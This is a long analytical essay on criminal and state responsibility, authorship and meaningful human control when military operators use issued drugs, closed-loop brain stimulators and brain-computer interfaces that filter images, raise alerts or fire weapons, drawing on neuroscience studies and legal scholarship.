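Issuing a drug or device is only partly like giving an order. A soldier ordered to shoot a prisoner can recognise the order as unlawful and refuse. He cannot refuse a burst of adrenaline, though the adrenaline is not an instruction to shoot anybody. A commander who raised a squad's aggression before sending it to guard prisoners, knowing that the previous squad had beaten some to death in that state, would come close to having ordered the violence. A commander who only wanted to wake a tired sentry would not, even if the sentry then committed a crime.

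### Who answers if the law excuses the soldier?

White proposes extending command responsibility to the officers who approve these weapons and the developers who build them. They are more likely to know how often the weapon errs, and he thinks the threat of prosecution would encourage them to make it more accurate. He warns that states could otherwise use the technology to escape punishment for war crimes.

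The existing doctrine of command responsibility is a weak basis for holding commanders or developers liable. As White describes it, the prosecution must show that the defendant was a superior, that he knew or had reason to suspect that his subordinates were breaking the laws of war, and that he failed to take appropriate measures. If the pilot committed no crime because he never acted, it is unclear what crime the commander failed to prevent. A developer is also not usually the pilot's superior.

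Article 25 of the Rome Statute avoids the first difficulty, because it says a person can commit a crime through someone else, whether or not that other person is criminally responsible. A general who deliberately uses a brain-controlled weapon to kill civilians can therefore be guilty even if the soldier wearing the headset is innocent. But the general must have the required intent and knowledge, so he probably isn't guilty under this rule if he merely approved the weapon too quickly, without reading the test results. Careless approval is far more likely than a plan to murder civilians.

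Developers are harder to hold criminally liable. White cites the Zyklon B case, in which a British military court convicted suppliers of the poison gas used in Nazi camps because they knew it was killing people there. An engineer who honestly reports that an interface misidentifies one target in fifty has not done anything comparable, and the officer who fields it anyway is more to blame. An engineer who hides the error rate deserves more of the blame, but if he did not know of a planned crime, he may be guilty of fraud or negligence rather than a war crime.

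The same reasoning applies to the doctor who prescribes a go pill. A flight surgeon who follows the rules is not responsible for a crime that nobody could foresee. If she keeps prescribing the drug to a pilot who has become paranoid on it, she may face professional discipline or a charge of dereliction of duty. To convict her of a war crime, a prosecutor would normally have to show that she knew much more about what the pilot was going to do than that he was paranoid.

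State responsibility works differently, because it does not require anybody to be guilty of a crime. A state is responsible for what its soldiers do in their official capacity, even if they disobey instructions. Harrison Dinniss and Kleffner note, however, that some violations depend on intent. They argue that if an enhancement had destroyed soldiers' ability to form the intent that genocide requires, it would be impossible to establish that their state had broken its obligation not to commit genocide. That conclusion seems too generous to the state if the officials who ordered the enhancement had that intent themselves.

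Many targeting rules do not raise this difficulty. If a drone crew on an issued drug kills a family because nobody took feasible steps to check who was in the compound, the state has broken its duty to take precautions, even if every member of the crew has a defence. The state must stop the practice if it continues, and may owe compensation. No one goes to prison for the state's breach, so a state might prefer to pay and not pursue the officers who approved the drug. But a claim over the deaths would not depend on proving how the drug affected the operator's mind.

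## Is a decision still the operator's own if a device stimulated the brain first?

A court can convict or acquit a soldier without settling whether the decision to fire was really his own. Closed-loop devices cast the most doubt on this authorship because they alter the brain at moments the operator does not choose. No weapon operator is known to use one, but engineers have tried one on healthy students in a laboratory, and doctors already treat patients with implants that adjust themselves.

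### One cycle of a closed-loop device

In *Closed-Loop Transcranial Electrical Neurostimulation for Sustained Attention Enhancement* (2024), Caravati, Barbeni and colleagues used a headset that records brain activity and passes a weak current through the scalp. Ten students watched letters appear on a screen for 15 minutes and responded whenever an X followed an A.

Suppose a drone operator is wearing this headset at four in the morning. Every three seconds the software calculates how irregular her brain signal is, because irregularity tends to be higher when people concentrate. After a minute it averages the last twenty values. If the average is below a personal threshold set from earlier sessions, the software treats her attention as having lapsed and checks her theta activity, a slow brain rhythm. If theta is high, it moves the current from the front of her head towards the back. Otherwise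 it changes the current's strength. (The paper says it lowers the current, but this is probably a mistake, because the currents rose from 1 milliampere to about 1.5 during the test.) It then measures for another minute and repeats the process.

Before the shift, the operator can find out what the threshold and the maximum current are, and agree or refuse. While the headset is only measuring, she has nothing to object to, though a display could show her the reading. The best time to ask her is just after the software classifies her as inattentive. It makes changes only once a minute, so it could wait a few seconds for her answer, but this version acts automatically. Once the current changes, she may feel tingling without knowing what it means, and if the designers have given her no switch, she can object only by taking the headset off. The next measurement checks only whether her brain signal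 has recovered, so the software would record a success even if she were now wide awake but too quick to judge that something is a weapon.

*Closed-Loop Neuroscience and Non-Invasive Brain Stimulation* (Zrenner, Belardinelli and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes a loop that follows the state of the brain from one that follows the task a person is doing. The students' headset has only the first kind, so it would have no information about the compound or the children. It could also misread the operator. In four of the ten students, theta activity rose during stimulation at the front of the head, and Caravati and colleagues thought this might reflect either mental fatigue or immersion in the task. A device like this might therefore treat an operator staring at a man with a long thin object the same way whether she was drifting off or thinking hard.

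With the adaptive current, the students answered correctly 94.0 per cent of the time, against 90.8 per cent with no stimulation, and responded about 39 milliseconds faster. They were about 21 milliseconds faster than with a fixed current, but not significantly more accurate. There was no sham treatment, so some of the benefit may have come from expecting to improve. The students also did the tests in a fixed order, so practice may have helped too, but it can't explain the whole gain because they did worse again in a final test without stimulation.

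### Three tests of authorship

In 1971 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt pointed out that people have desires about their own desires. An addict may want a drug and also wish he did not want it. On a simple version of Frankfurt's view, a motive is a person's own if they would endorse it on reflection, and the unwilling addict's craving fails this test.

Fischer and Ravizza's test is responsiveness to reasons, the idea behind the tracking condition. The person must be able to recognise strong reasons and act on them in a broad enough range of circumstances, though not perfectly. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, where Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set out their conditions, lists both potent drugs and direct manipulation of the brain as excuses. Fischer and Ravizza also require that the process be the person's own, which brings their theory close to the next test.

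Under a historical test, whether a decision is the operator's own depends on how the motive behind it arose. *Historical Moral Responsibility and Manipulation via Deletion* (De Marco, 2021) discusses Pat, a mediocre father who felt guilty and spent years making himself a good one. His values as a parent are now so strong that in some situations he cannot act against them, but they are plainly his. If somebody had installed the same values in his brain overnight, it would be much less clear that he deserved the credit. De Marco thinks existing versions of this test need revising because they focus on how a person acquired her attitudes, and a manipulator could instead delete the ones that stood in the way.

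Sharp and Wasserman (2016), in *Deep Brain Stimulation, Historicism, and Moral Responsibility*, apply a historical view of responsibility to real patients and argue that some kinds of brain modification can reduce a person's responsibility. In the imaginary cases behind such views, as De Marco (2019) describes them in *Brain Interventions, Moral Responsibility, and Control over One's Mental Life*, a manipulator implants a whole set of desires and values and removes competing ones, and the victim then does something very out of character. These cases are more drastic than anything a stimulator does, since a headset would at most shift one tendency for a few minutes.

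### Alertness, risk and choice

A device that only restores alertness passes all three tests. When the operator's attention drifts, the headset changes the current, and she sees the children climb out of the truck. She would endorse being awake, she responds to children she might otherwise have missed, and her wish to spare them comes from her own past, not from the current. Richter (2026), in *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces*, reaches a similar conclusion. He divides autonomy into operational, strategic and moral levels and argues that people can delegate the lower levels to a machine without losing their moral autonomy.

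Nobody has built a device that raises an operator's willingness to take risks. If one were used on her, she might act like the overconfident operator on a stimulant, mistaking the length of pipe for a rocket launcher and firing without a second look, and still pass the test of responding to reasons. She would fail the historical test, because her boldness came from a current she had no chance to assess. If the device worked by removing her caution, De Marco's point about deletion would apply directly.

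Frankfurt's test gives different answers at different times. At the moment of firing, she would probably endorse the shot, because the device has changed the mood in which she judges it. *When “altering brain function” becomes “mind control”* describes an experiment by the physiologist José Delgado and his colleagues on a reserved man with epilepsy. Within thirty seconds of stimulation deep in his brain, he became friendly and talkative, and went on to joke and sing loudly. The euphoria lasted about ten minutes and returned in other sessions. If somebody had asked him during those ten minutes whether he endorsed his good mood, his answer would have deserved very little weight.

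It would be better to ask the operator the next afternoon instead, when she is rested and the stimulation is off. But by then she may know that the man was a plumber, and people disown many decisions they made unaided once they learn the outcome. The fairest test would show her the same footage again without telling her what the man was carrying.

If a device prompts a particular choice, such as firing, so strongly that the operator fires with the children in full view, she is no longer responding to reasons. A weak prompt affects only the cases she finds evenly balanced, so she passes that test, and she may well endorse the shot too if the prompt feels like her own idea. She fails only the historical test, and that result seems right here. Suppose that in 100 close cases she would fire 50 times unaided and 60 times with the prompt. Whoever chose the device's setting has then caused ten more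 attacks, even though each of the 60 decisions looks like hers and nobody could identify the ten that were not.

### When stimulation feels like a decision

The best-known evidence that an artificial impulse can feel like one's own comes from brain surgery. For *Movement Intention After Parietal Cortex Stimulation in Humans* (2009), Desmurget, Reilly and colleagues stimulated the brains of seven patients who were awake during their operations. According to The Psychologist, a British magazine, three were stimulated in the parietal cortex, towards the back of the head, and four in the premotor cortex, further forward.

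The parietal patients felt a strong desire to move a hand, arm or foot, or to move their lips and talk. With a stronger current, they believed they had done so, although recordings from their muscles showed no activity. One man felt a desire to lick his lips and then, with more current, said, "I moved my mouth. I talked. What did I say?" Yong (2009), in *Electrical stimulation produces feelings of free will*, reports that the patients used words such as "will" and "desire" without prompting. When the premotor patients were stimulated, their limbs and mouths moved, but they firmly denied it.

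These striking results show less about weapons than they seem to. The current made some patients want to move and made others move without wanting to, but it never made a patient want to move and then move. A device would have to do both to make an operator fire and feel that she had chosen to. In 1991 Itzhak Fried stimulated a different area, the supplementary motor area, and produced an urge to move and, with more current, a movement. But Yong reports that those urges felt irrepressible and seemed to go beyond the patients' own will. *Free will debates* also points out that Desmurget and colleagues never tested whether people could tell a stimulated intention from one of their own.

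*Physical Control of the Mind* (Delgado, 1969) describes a closer and much older case, in which a patient turned his head and slowly moved his body from side to side, as if looking for something, whenever the current was on. Delgado repeated the stimulation six times over two days. Each time, the patient regarded the movement as spontaneous and gave a sensible explanation for it, such as "I am looking for my slippers" or "I heard a noise". The patient passes Frankfurt's test, at least on the surface, even though someone else started the movement by switching on the current.

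But Delgado could not tell whether the patient was justifying a movement or whether the current had caused a hallucination, which the patient then got up to investigate. If he hallucinated a noise, he had a reason to look, though a false one. The question "What are you doing?" also invites an explanation. Sjöberg (2022), in *Brain stimulation and elicited memories*, makes a related point about patients who seem to recall the past under stimulation. The current may produce a mental event that they mistake for a memory, and the conversation with the surgeon may influence how they interpret it. Not all of Delgado's patients claimed the movements as their own. One tried to keep his fingers straight, failed, and said, "I guess, Doctor, that your electricity is stronger than my will."

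People can also be wrong about whether they have carried out a decision. Fornia, Puglisi and colleagues (2020), in *Direct electrical stimulation of the premotor cortex shuts down awareness*, asked patients to keep turning a handle during awake surgery and to say "OK" or "STOP" depending on how the movement was going. Stimulating either the premotor cortex or an area that processes touch stopped the hand. Patients always noticed this when the touch area was stimulated, but when the premotor cortex was stimulated, they said "OK" in eight of nine trials while the hand was completely still. Four more patients, questioned just afterwards, all said they had done the task correctly. The numbers are small, but the finding matters for the opportunity to refuse, because an operator with a similar disturbance might believe she had pressed the abort switch when she had not.

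Surgeons place those electrodes directly on the brain. Stimulation from outside the head has had much less consistent effects on what people choose. *Superstitious conditioning shapes the illusory experience of free will under causal determinism* recounts an experiment in which magnetic pulses influenced which finger people moved, although they felt their choice was free. Thirugnanasambandam, Contreras-Castro and Hallett (2019), in *Dual-hemispheric transcranial direct current stimulation (tDCS) over primary motor cortex*, cite the opposite finding, that single pulses cannot change the choice without disturbing the sense of volition. They applied a weak current to 13 healthy adults, and it did not affect which movements they chose. Hirayama, Koga and colleagues (2021), in *Transcranial direct current stimulation of the posterior parietal cortex*, biased which hand 16 volunteers used by applying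 2 milliamperes over a different area for ten minutes. Fitzpatrick, Dundon and Valyear (2022), in *Hand choice is unaffected by high frequency continuous theta burst*, found that magnetic pulses to the same region did not affect hand choice.

People usually have little reason to prefer one hand to the other, so their choice of hand should be easy to influence. An operator generally has strong reasons for and against firing. The experiments are therefore weak evidence that a headset could push her towards a particular decision, though she might be easier to influence when the evidence for and against firing is evenly balanced.

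### Patients who live with a stimulator

In deep brain stimulation, surgeons implant electrodes deep in the brain and connect them to a battery-powered stimulator. Doctors mainly use it to treat Parkinson's disease, and researchers are also testing it for severe depression and obsessive-compulsive disorder. Patients live with the device for years, so they can say much more about whether their decisions feel like their own than someone whose brain is stimulated only during surgery.

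Patients' accounts differ. Richter quotes Parkinson's patients who said "I feel like a robot" and "I feel like an electric doll". If anything, they felt less ownership of their actions than before, and did not mistake the device's influence for their own will, as Delgado's patient may have done. *Personal and relational changes following deep brain stimulation for treatment-resistant depression*, a study of six patients and five caregivers, found that patients who benefited felt reconnected with who they had been before the illness, though still far from who they wanted to be. *Beyond the Numbers* (2026) describes a "burden of normalcy" in people whose obsessive-compulsive disorder improved, because they had to work out who they were without it.

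Philosophers may have given too much weight to the alarming cases. *Complications and Ethical Challenges in Neurosurgery for Psychiatric Disorders* (2025) reports that changes in personality or identity are not the norm and are usually mild and temporary. *Current Neuroethical Perspectives on Deep Brain Stimulation and Neuromodulation for Neuropsychiatric Disorders* (2025) reviewed 77 publications on the ethics of the treatment and classified 65 as texts and opinions. Only ten were interview studies, and two contained quantitative data.

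Most of these patients had open-loop stimulators. Adaptive (closed-loop) stimulators are now on the market for Parkinson's disease. *Chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson’s disease* (2025) compared adaptive with constant stimulation in eight patients, for two weeks each. Their overall well-being improved on the adaptive setting, and six of the eight chose to keep it, but they knew which setting they were on. The researchers also had to deal with recording artefacts that made the device adjust itself wrongly. *Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation for Parkinson's Disease* (2026) describes the first large trial in patients' homes, which enrolled 68 people, and notes that long-term results are still scarce.

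A patient who chooses to keep an adaptive stimulator endorses it in a sense, but that device treats stiffness and tremor. One researcher interviewed for *Researcher Perspectives on Ethical Considerations in Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation Trials* thought that patients see a tremor as a dysfunction, whereas mood, anxiety and energy are much closer to a person's core. Of those interviewed, 57 per cent raised concerns about autonomy and control. Such concerns get less attention in the engineering literature. *Ethical gaps in closed-loop neurotechnology* (2025) reviewed 66 studies of closed-loop devices and found only one with a section on ethics.

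Klein and colleagues asked 15 people with ordinary stimulators what they thought of a closed-loop version controlled by brain signals. According to *Using brain-computer interfaces*, some welcomed the idea and others opposed it. Some expected to express themselves better, while others feared a distorted sense of self. Participants also raised the possibility that other people would hold the device responsible for what its user did. *Embodiment and Estrangement* also reports mixed reactions, from interviews with six people with epilepsy whose implants warned them of seizures but did not stimulate the brain. One felt more in control and gained confidence, while another said the device made her feel she had no control.

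### From patients to operators

We can infer almost nothing about healthy operators from the rates and proportions in these studies. The patients have an illness that may itself affect how they experience their actions, and many take drugs for it. A surgeon's electrode also touches the brain, whereas much of the current from a headset never gets through the skull. Moreno and colleagues warn against treating headsets as harmless for that reason, because a device worn on the skin that changes how somebody thinks may be functionally equivalent to an implant. That is true if it produces the same change, but no headset has yet produced anything like the effects that Desmurget or Delgado described.

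Patients and operators also want different things from a stimulator. A patient with depression can compare herself with the person she was before she fell ill. The closest equivalent for an operator is her rested self, which is a sensible comparison if the device restores alertness, but much less so if it makes her bolder than she has ever been. Unlike a patient, who gets most of the benefit of her treatment, an operator is given stimulation that mostly benefits the army.

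An operator's sincere report that "I meant to do that" does not prove that the decision was her own. This one finding does apply to operators, because a single good example is enough to establish it. Investigators should therefore compare an operator's account with the device's record of when it stimulated her. Her feeling of control is also evidence, but researchers dispute how well anyone can measure it.

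### Is consent in advance enough?

An operator has agreed to wear a headset that stimulates her brain to keep her alert. She knows that it adjusts the current without her approval, and she has tried it in training. At four in the morning, she sees a man carry a long thin object into a house, and she stops to think. The headset classifies her stillness as a lapse in attention and changes the current. She fires a few seconds later. She would have refused the change if given the choice, because her mind had not wandered.

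The operator's consent to automatic stimulation does not show that the shot came from her own reasons, though it does mean that the army did not wrong her by stimulating her and that she bears some responsibility for wearing the headset. There is a fairly strong case that her consent covers each adjustment, because the device is meant to act without asking, and nobody can approve every adjustment and still benefit from automatic ones. A patient under anaesthetic likewise accepts dozens of changes to her drugs without approving any of them. But the patient makes no decisions while she is unconscious, so it doesn't matter whether the changes leave her decisions her own, as it does for an operator who is deciding whether to fire.

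A Dutch case that Albert Leentjens and colleagues published in 2004 clarifies the difference. A man with severe Parkinson's disease could move acceptably with his stimulator on, but the stimulation made him manic. He ran up serious debts and was not competent to make his own decisions. With the stimulation reduced, he was competent but bedridden. While competent, he chose to live in a psychiatric hospital with the stimulator on. His choice deserved respect, especially since he had experienced both conditions. But it did not make him competent to handle his money once he was manic again, which is partly why he needed the hospital.

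An operator who agrees to use a closed-loop brain device may not fully understand what she is accepting. *Freedom of Thought and Mental Integrity* notes that these devices are meant to respond during the relevant brain activity or before the symptom appears, which may leave the user no time to judge whether the response is right. The people Klein and colleagues interviewed also found it hard to understand all the risks of such a device.

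Her consent would mean more if it covered a definite rule, such as changing the current after a minute below a stated threshold, up to 1.5 milliamperes. Agreeing to whatever improves her performance, or to software that somebody later updates, would be much closer to agreeing to anything. The army could also program the headset to hold its settings steady from the moment she starts to consider a target, and to sound an alarm if her attention seems to drift. She would notice the alarm and could ignore it. This would have few drawbacks with a device that adjusts itself only once a minute, and it would prevent most cases she would reject.

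### Coffee, training and orders

Defenders of such devices can reply that nobody demands this much of other influences. The operator does not reflect on how a cup of coffee affects her judgment. She did not approve each reflex she learned in training, and an order may push her towards a particular choice much harder than any headset. If her decisions are still her own despite these influences, it seems arbitrary to say that a small current makes them no longer hers.

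The reply works for an alertness device, because there is no reason to be more suspicious of a headset than of coffee if both only keep the operator awake. It is less convincing for a closed-loop device, which reacts to her state of mind. Coffee has much the same effect whether she is bored or agonising over the man in the doorway, but a closed-loop device may stimulate her brain because she has paused, and she may have paused to consider whether to look again.

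Orders differ from stimulation, as they do from a burst of adrenaline, because the operator can recognise and refuse an order but not a change in her own boldness. If a device openly showed her its software's recommendation to fire, that would be more like an order or advice, and the main worry would be whether she trusted it too much.

Training is the hardest comparison. It usually takes months, and a soldier, like Pat, can notice how it is changing her and object. But armies also drill recruits on human-shaped targets so that they will shoot without stopping to think, and few recruits can reflect on that or refuse it. By the historical test, some of the resulting readiness to fire is no more the soldier's own than the boldness a headset produces. The test may be too strict, or some of the drills may be harder to defend than armies suppose.

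## Is the operator in control if an interface filters, prompts or fires on brain signals?

Unlike a stimulator, an interface that only reads brain signals can leave the operator's brain unaltered, but it can still take over part of her job. How much depends on what the engineers connect the signal to. Suppose the drone operator has to find armed men in a thousand images of the land around the walled compound. The same brain signal could drive three kinds of interface. A ranking interface would show her the images very fast, record her brain's response to each, and set aside the promising ones for her to study closely. An alerting interface would sound a warning as soon as her brain responded, and she would act on it at once. A firing interface would launch the weapon on the response itself, as in Koecke's Mode B.

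### Ten images a second

In rapid serial visual presentation, images appear one after another in the same place on a screen, often at ten or more a second. Viewers have no time to look around within a picture, but they can often tell that something they were searching for has gone by. When it does, electrodes on the scalp can pick up an evoked response, a brief voltage change that follows the event. In an earlier experiment by Mathan, Erdogmus and colleagues, mentioned in their 2008 paper *Rapid image analysis using neural signals*, the response to ships in satellite images began to stand out after about 150 milliseconds. Koecke puts the usable response at 250 to 500 milliseconds. At ten images a second, several more pictures have appeared by then, so the computer has to match each response to the image that caused it. Key presses are less useful for this because they come later and their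 timing varies more.

The response is also faint, at 1 to 10 microvolts against background activity of 10 to 100, and a blink can hide it. Researchers used to show the same image many times and average the recordings, which is too slow for a quick search. Newer software compares many electrodes at once and estimates, from a single showing, the probability that the person saw a target.

The signal carries very little information about what kind of target the operator saw. *Phase I Analysis Report for UCSD/SoCal NIA Team* (Makeig, 2007), a report to DARPA, describes software that was trained on two analysts' responses to aeroplanes and then used to find helipads. The test was meant to show that the response did not depend on the target's shape, which is useful in a search tool but worrying in a trigger. If the response marks whatever the operator finds relevant or surprising, a child climbing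 out of a truck full of fighters might well produce one.

### What the image-analyst tests measured

Makeig's report came from Neurotechnology for Intelligence Analysts, one of the two DARPA programmes that recorded target-detection signals. According to *Mind Meld for Sat Sort* (2005), the programme's manager, Amy Kruse, told a conference that year that the brain registers a find before the analyst is aware of it and can signal it "three times faster than the analyst can respond".

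Three government analysts looked for helipads in about 16,700 small clips from a large satellite image, at twelve clips a second. On average, the interface flagged 99 of 111 helipads in 41 minutes, along with 3,054 clips that contained no helipad. The same analysts found only 28 of 113 when they searched in the ordinary way, but Makeig notes that they went through the images rather quickly, perhaps because of how the researchers had worded the instructions. The comparison therefore probably overstates the interface's advantage.

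Mathan and colleagues, whom DARPA also funded, had seven military analysts search for surface-to-air missile sites in satellite images that covered more than 200 square kilometres on average. In ordinary searches, the analysts used mapping software and took as long as they liked. In fast searches, a computer cut the image into tiles and showed most of the analysts ten a second, in five-second bursts. The analysts pressed a key when they saw a site, and the software combined the key presses with their brain signals, giving the brain signals twice as much weight. The fast method covered the ground almost six times as quickly. It found 96 per cent of the sites, compared with 87 per cent for ordinary search, but averaged 3.9 false alarms, compared with 0.8. With only seven analysts, neither the difference in sites found nor the difference in false alarms was statistically significant.

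The software turned its scores into a map with hotspots, and an analyst could zoom in on a hotspot to check it. But Mathan and colleagues counted a site as found if a hotspot overlapped it, so their figures measure the filter's performance and not how well analysts judged the hotspots afterwards, which is where a person would exercise control. AFCEA, a military communications association, reported that DARPA later planned to hand the system over to the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery for the American government, but a planned handover does not show that analysts use the system.

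### Nine hits and fifty false alarms

Suppose that ten of the operator's 1,000 images contain an armed man. The interface detects 90 per cent of targets, so it flags nine of those ten images. It also raises a false alarm on 5 per cent of the other 990, or about 50. Only about 15 per cent of the flagged images therefore contain an armed man, because images without one are so much more common.

A firing interface would attack 59 times, and about 50 of those attacks would be mistakes. With a ranking interface, the operator looks at 59 pictures instead, which takes about three minutes at three seconds each, compared with 50 minutes for the full thousand. If she keeps the nine armed men and rejects 45 of the 50 false alarms, five mistakes remain, each made after she had time to look at the picture.

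Makeig's test had a worse ratio, with about 31 false alarms for every helipad. Checking all the flagged clips at two seconds each would have taken another hour and three-quarters, though an analyst could probably have dismissed neighbouring clips together. Engineers can reduce false alarms by requiring a stronger brain response before the interface flags an image, but it will miss more targets.

She cannot find the tenth armed man by reviewing the flagged images, because he is in one of the 941 that the interface did not flag. She has no reason to go back to those, and if she checked 100 of them at random, she would have only about a one in ten chance of finding him.

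A missed fighter is mainly a danger to her own side, but the duty to take precautions also requires her to look for civilians. If she uses the same interface to search for children near the compound, and it leaves out the one image that shows them, she may study the others carefully and still wrongly believe that no children are there. So with a ranking interface she controls how she judges the images she reviews, but whoever sets the threshold partly controls which images those are. An army that used one before an attack would have good reason to set the threshold low when searching for civilians, and to accept a long and tedious review.

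### Warnings the operator acts on at once

The other DARPA programme, the Cognitive Technology Threat Warning System, was meant for soldiers watching their surroundings. A wide-angle camera records the scene and an algorithm picks out possible threats. An operator wearing an electrode cap then views the selected images at about ten a second, and the computer uses her P300 responses to sort the likely threats from the rest.

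DARPA's own release, *Linking human brainwaves, improved sensors and cognitive algorithms to improve target detection* (2012), reports that the camera and algorithm produced 810 false alarms an hour without the operator and five with her, and that the complete system recognised 91 per cent of targets. It compares the false alarms with 2,304 "target events" an hour, a term it does not define. That works out at 35 per cent without her and 0.2 per cent with her, the same rates that MIT Technology Review reports. According to the magazine, they came from an experiment in which a participant reviewed footage shot at military test sites.

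This is an impressive contribution from a person who is barely deciding anything. But the incidents in the test were things like people on foot and approaching vehicles, according to MIT Technology Review, and noticing a man is much easier than telling a fighter from a farmer. Computer vision has also improved a great deal since 2012, so the operator's brain would probably add less today. And she can respond only to what the algorithm selects, so her second look cannot recover a target it left out. When DARPA added a radar, an independent sensor, detection rose to 100 per cent, presumably because the radar could pick up targets that the camera, the algorithm or the operator had missed.

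An operator at a base would have plenty of time to check five false alarms an hour, but a soldier on patrol might fire on the warning. Lubell and Al-Khateeb's worry that such a soldier could become a conduit for a machine applies here, although the system they imagine goes further than DARPA's and sends an AI's warning straight into the brain. In their example, the soldier turns towards the enemy and fires instinctively. He is technically "in the loop", because the weapon needs his decision before it fires, but Lubell and Al-Khateeb ask whether that decision is anything more than the execution of the AI's commands. They point out that people are known to trust machines too readily, especially rapid-reaction systems such as missile defences. If the AI had learned from wars in a single region, it might associate certain ethnic groups with the enemy, and the soldier would act on that bias, believing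 he had seen a threat.

How far he becomes a conduit depends partly on the content of the warning. "Movement on the left" tells him where to look but leaves him to find out what is there, while "Enemy on the left" tells him both. It also depends on how accurate the system is. If half the warnings turn out to be false, he will learn to look before he shoots. If 99 in 100 are right, firing at once will seem sensible, and he will be least prepared for the one that is wrong. Civilians might still be safer with him than with an unaided soldier who makes more mistakes, so a good alerting interface could both reduce wrongful deaths and weaken his authorship of the decision.

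Before issuing such a device, an army could measure the problem by mixing false warnings into an exercise and counting how often soldiers fired anyway. Lubell and Al-Khateeb call for research into whether people can recognise what comes from the AI, and for training them to do so.

### Koecke's argument against the firing interface

Koecke thinks Mode A, in which the soldier fires by imagining a button press, is lawful. The soldier can hesitate, watch the man with the rifle a little longer, and decide not to fire, so he can follow the targeting rules as well as someone who operates a remote weapon by hand.

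Koecke's objection to Mode B would hold even if quick, unconscious recognition were quite good, and she allows that it may be. People do well at these tasks when they only have to spot whether a combatant is present, but less well when they have to choose whom to engage. She cites 2017 work by Amar Marathe and colleagues at the U.S. Army Research Laboratory, in which participants had to engage people carrying guns and spare those without. Median error rates were between 5 and 12 per cent, depending on the set-up. A gun is also a much simpler cue than most of what decides whether somebody is a lawful target.

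She starts from the requirement that a weapon must let its user respect distinction and proportionality, and uses "meaningful human control" as shorthand for that ability. She treats the soldier as part of a means of warfare, which brings him into the legal review. One might argue that testing could establish such control. The soldier would respond to images in a simulation, then judge the same scenes consciously. If the two sets nearly always matched, he could predict that the gun would fire only when he would have chosen to.

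Koecke replies that Additional Protocol I requires constant care to spare civilians, and that an army cannot meet this continuous duty by testing a system before it goes into use. An obvious precaution is to let the same soldier decide consciously. If, as she argues, Mode B can at best equal the soldier it is attached to, nobody can claim that it might one day do better than a human, as defenders of autonomous weapons can claim of a machine. She also rejects the defence that the speed of combat makes conscious decisions impracticable, partly because armies set that speed through the weapons they choose.

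Koecke concludes that the soldier must be able to supervise his own unconscious responses, and she uses Kwik's elements of control to check whether he can. He can learn when his responses are reliable, choose not to use the interface in a crowded town, and limit how many targets the gun may engage in a given time. But he cannot call off a particular shot, because the computer acts on the first sign of his response, before he knows he has had one. Koecke argues that without this veto he lacks meaningful control, and that Mode B is therefore unlawful from the outset.

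The part of the argument about precautions is easier to defend than the rest, because saving a fraction of a second seldom justifies giving up the chance to look again.

The veto is harder to defend as a general requirement, because the law accepts many weapons that nobody can stop after firing. An artillery shell may be in the air for half a minute, and the gunner cannot stop it if a family walks into view. But the gunner consciously decided to attack that target before the weapon fired, which the Mode B soldier does not do.

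A defender of Mode B could argue that the soldier can make that decision in advance. Suppose he studies a trench, concludes that everybody in it is an enemy fighter, and switches the interface on for two minutes. That looks no worse than shelling the trench. But if one of the men raises his hands to surrender, the soldier is watching and could hold fire with an ordinary trigger. With Mode B, he would recognise the gesture a moment after the gun had fired. The army has given up a chance to spare somebody, which is Koecke's point about precautions again.

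Koecke admits that she may be reading too much into the rules on weapons. On another view, precautions belong to the law on particular attacks. An army could then lawfully develop and buy a Mode B weapon, but would have to take constant care whenever it used one.

### Does proportionality require inner reasoning?

The legal scholar Gregor Noll, as Koecke reports, objects more broadly. He argues that a combatant must use language and reason in a kind of inner argument to judge proportionality. An unconscious response contains no such argument, so in his view a soldier whose unconscious response fires a weapon is not applying humanitarian law at all.

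Koecke answers that soldiers in the heat of combat seldom put the law into words before they fire. The official commentary on the treaty describes proportionality as largely a matter of common sense and good faith, and she thinks a person might even be able to judge it unconsciously. She rejects Mode B because the soldier could not guide, predict or veto the result.

Her reply works against Noll's claim as a description of how soldiers behave, but it is less convincing about what an evoked response could contain. In the case of the mortar crew in the courtyard, a picture that lasts a fifth of a second cannot show what the mortar is shelling or how many families are indoors. Even if the soldier's brain could weigh all of that in the time, the interface would detect only that he had noticed something relevant.

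Noll's requirement is more plausible if the reasoning can happen before the attack. A commander and a lawyer might discuss the courtyard for an hour and decide that a small bomb is acceptable while the families are out. The soldier who later carries out the attack need not repeat their reasoning, but he does need to notice if the families have come home, and to be able to stop.

### How late can a person stop?

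Some evidence on stopping comes from a "duel" between people and a brain-computer interface, reported by Schultze-Kraft, Birman and colleagues (2015) in *The point of no return in vetoing self-initiated movements*. *Free Will and Neuroscience* describes how participants waited about two seconds after a green light came on, then pressed a floor button with one foot whenever they liked. They earned points if they pressed it before a red light signalled them to stop. At first the red light came on at random. The researchers used recordings from that phase to train the interface to recognise the readiness potential, a slow build-up of brain activity before a voluntary movement. The interface then switched on the red light when it predicted a press.

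People could often still cancel the movement after the build-up had started, but not if the red light came on less than about 200 milliseconds before the foot began to move. An earlier experiment by Matsuhashi and Hallett put this point of no return at about 130 milliseconds, according to *Probing for Intentions*. Both figures leave people slightly more time to change their minds than the readiness potential alone would suggest, and they fit Libet's idea that a late veto is possible.

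The experiment bears more directly on Mode A than on Mode B, because a readiness potential comes before a movement that somebody has chosen to make, whereas the evoked response used in Mode B follows an image. To save time, engineers could let the gun fire at the first signs that the soldier was preparing to imagine the button press. He would then lose the interval in which the people in the experiment changed their minds, and Mode A would have much the same defect as Mode B.

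*The Berlin Brain-Computer Interface*, a review that covers the same experiment, advises against triggering any critical action by detecting a movement in preparation, because the person could have reconsidered in the time saved. The point of no return also varies from one attempt to the next, so designers could not simply wait for it to pass. Gielas suggests that an interface could detect a soldier's intention to manoeuvre and start evasive action early. This is easier to accept, because a needless swerve can hurt people but usually does far less harm than a needless shot.

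### Adding a delay or a confirmation

If the missing veto is what makes Mode B unlawful, engineers could try to add one. They might program the gun to wait two seconds after the brain response and then fire unless the soldier objects. That would give him about half a second to become aware of the target, a second to judge it and a little time to react. But new images arrive every 200 to 500 milliseconds in Koecke's example, so between four and ten more would appear during the wait. He might not know which one the gun was about to fire on, so the display would have to freeze on that image.

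Even then, the gun fires after the delay if he does nothing. In the example with 1,000 images, about 50 of the 59 brain responses were false alarms. If he fails to object to one false alarm in ten, because he is tired or looking elsewhere, the gun makes about five wrongful attacks. If the gun instead waits for him to confirm each target, he may still confirm too readily, as the conduit argument implies, but the same lapses cause no shots.

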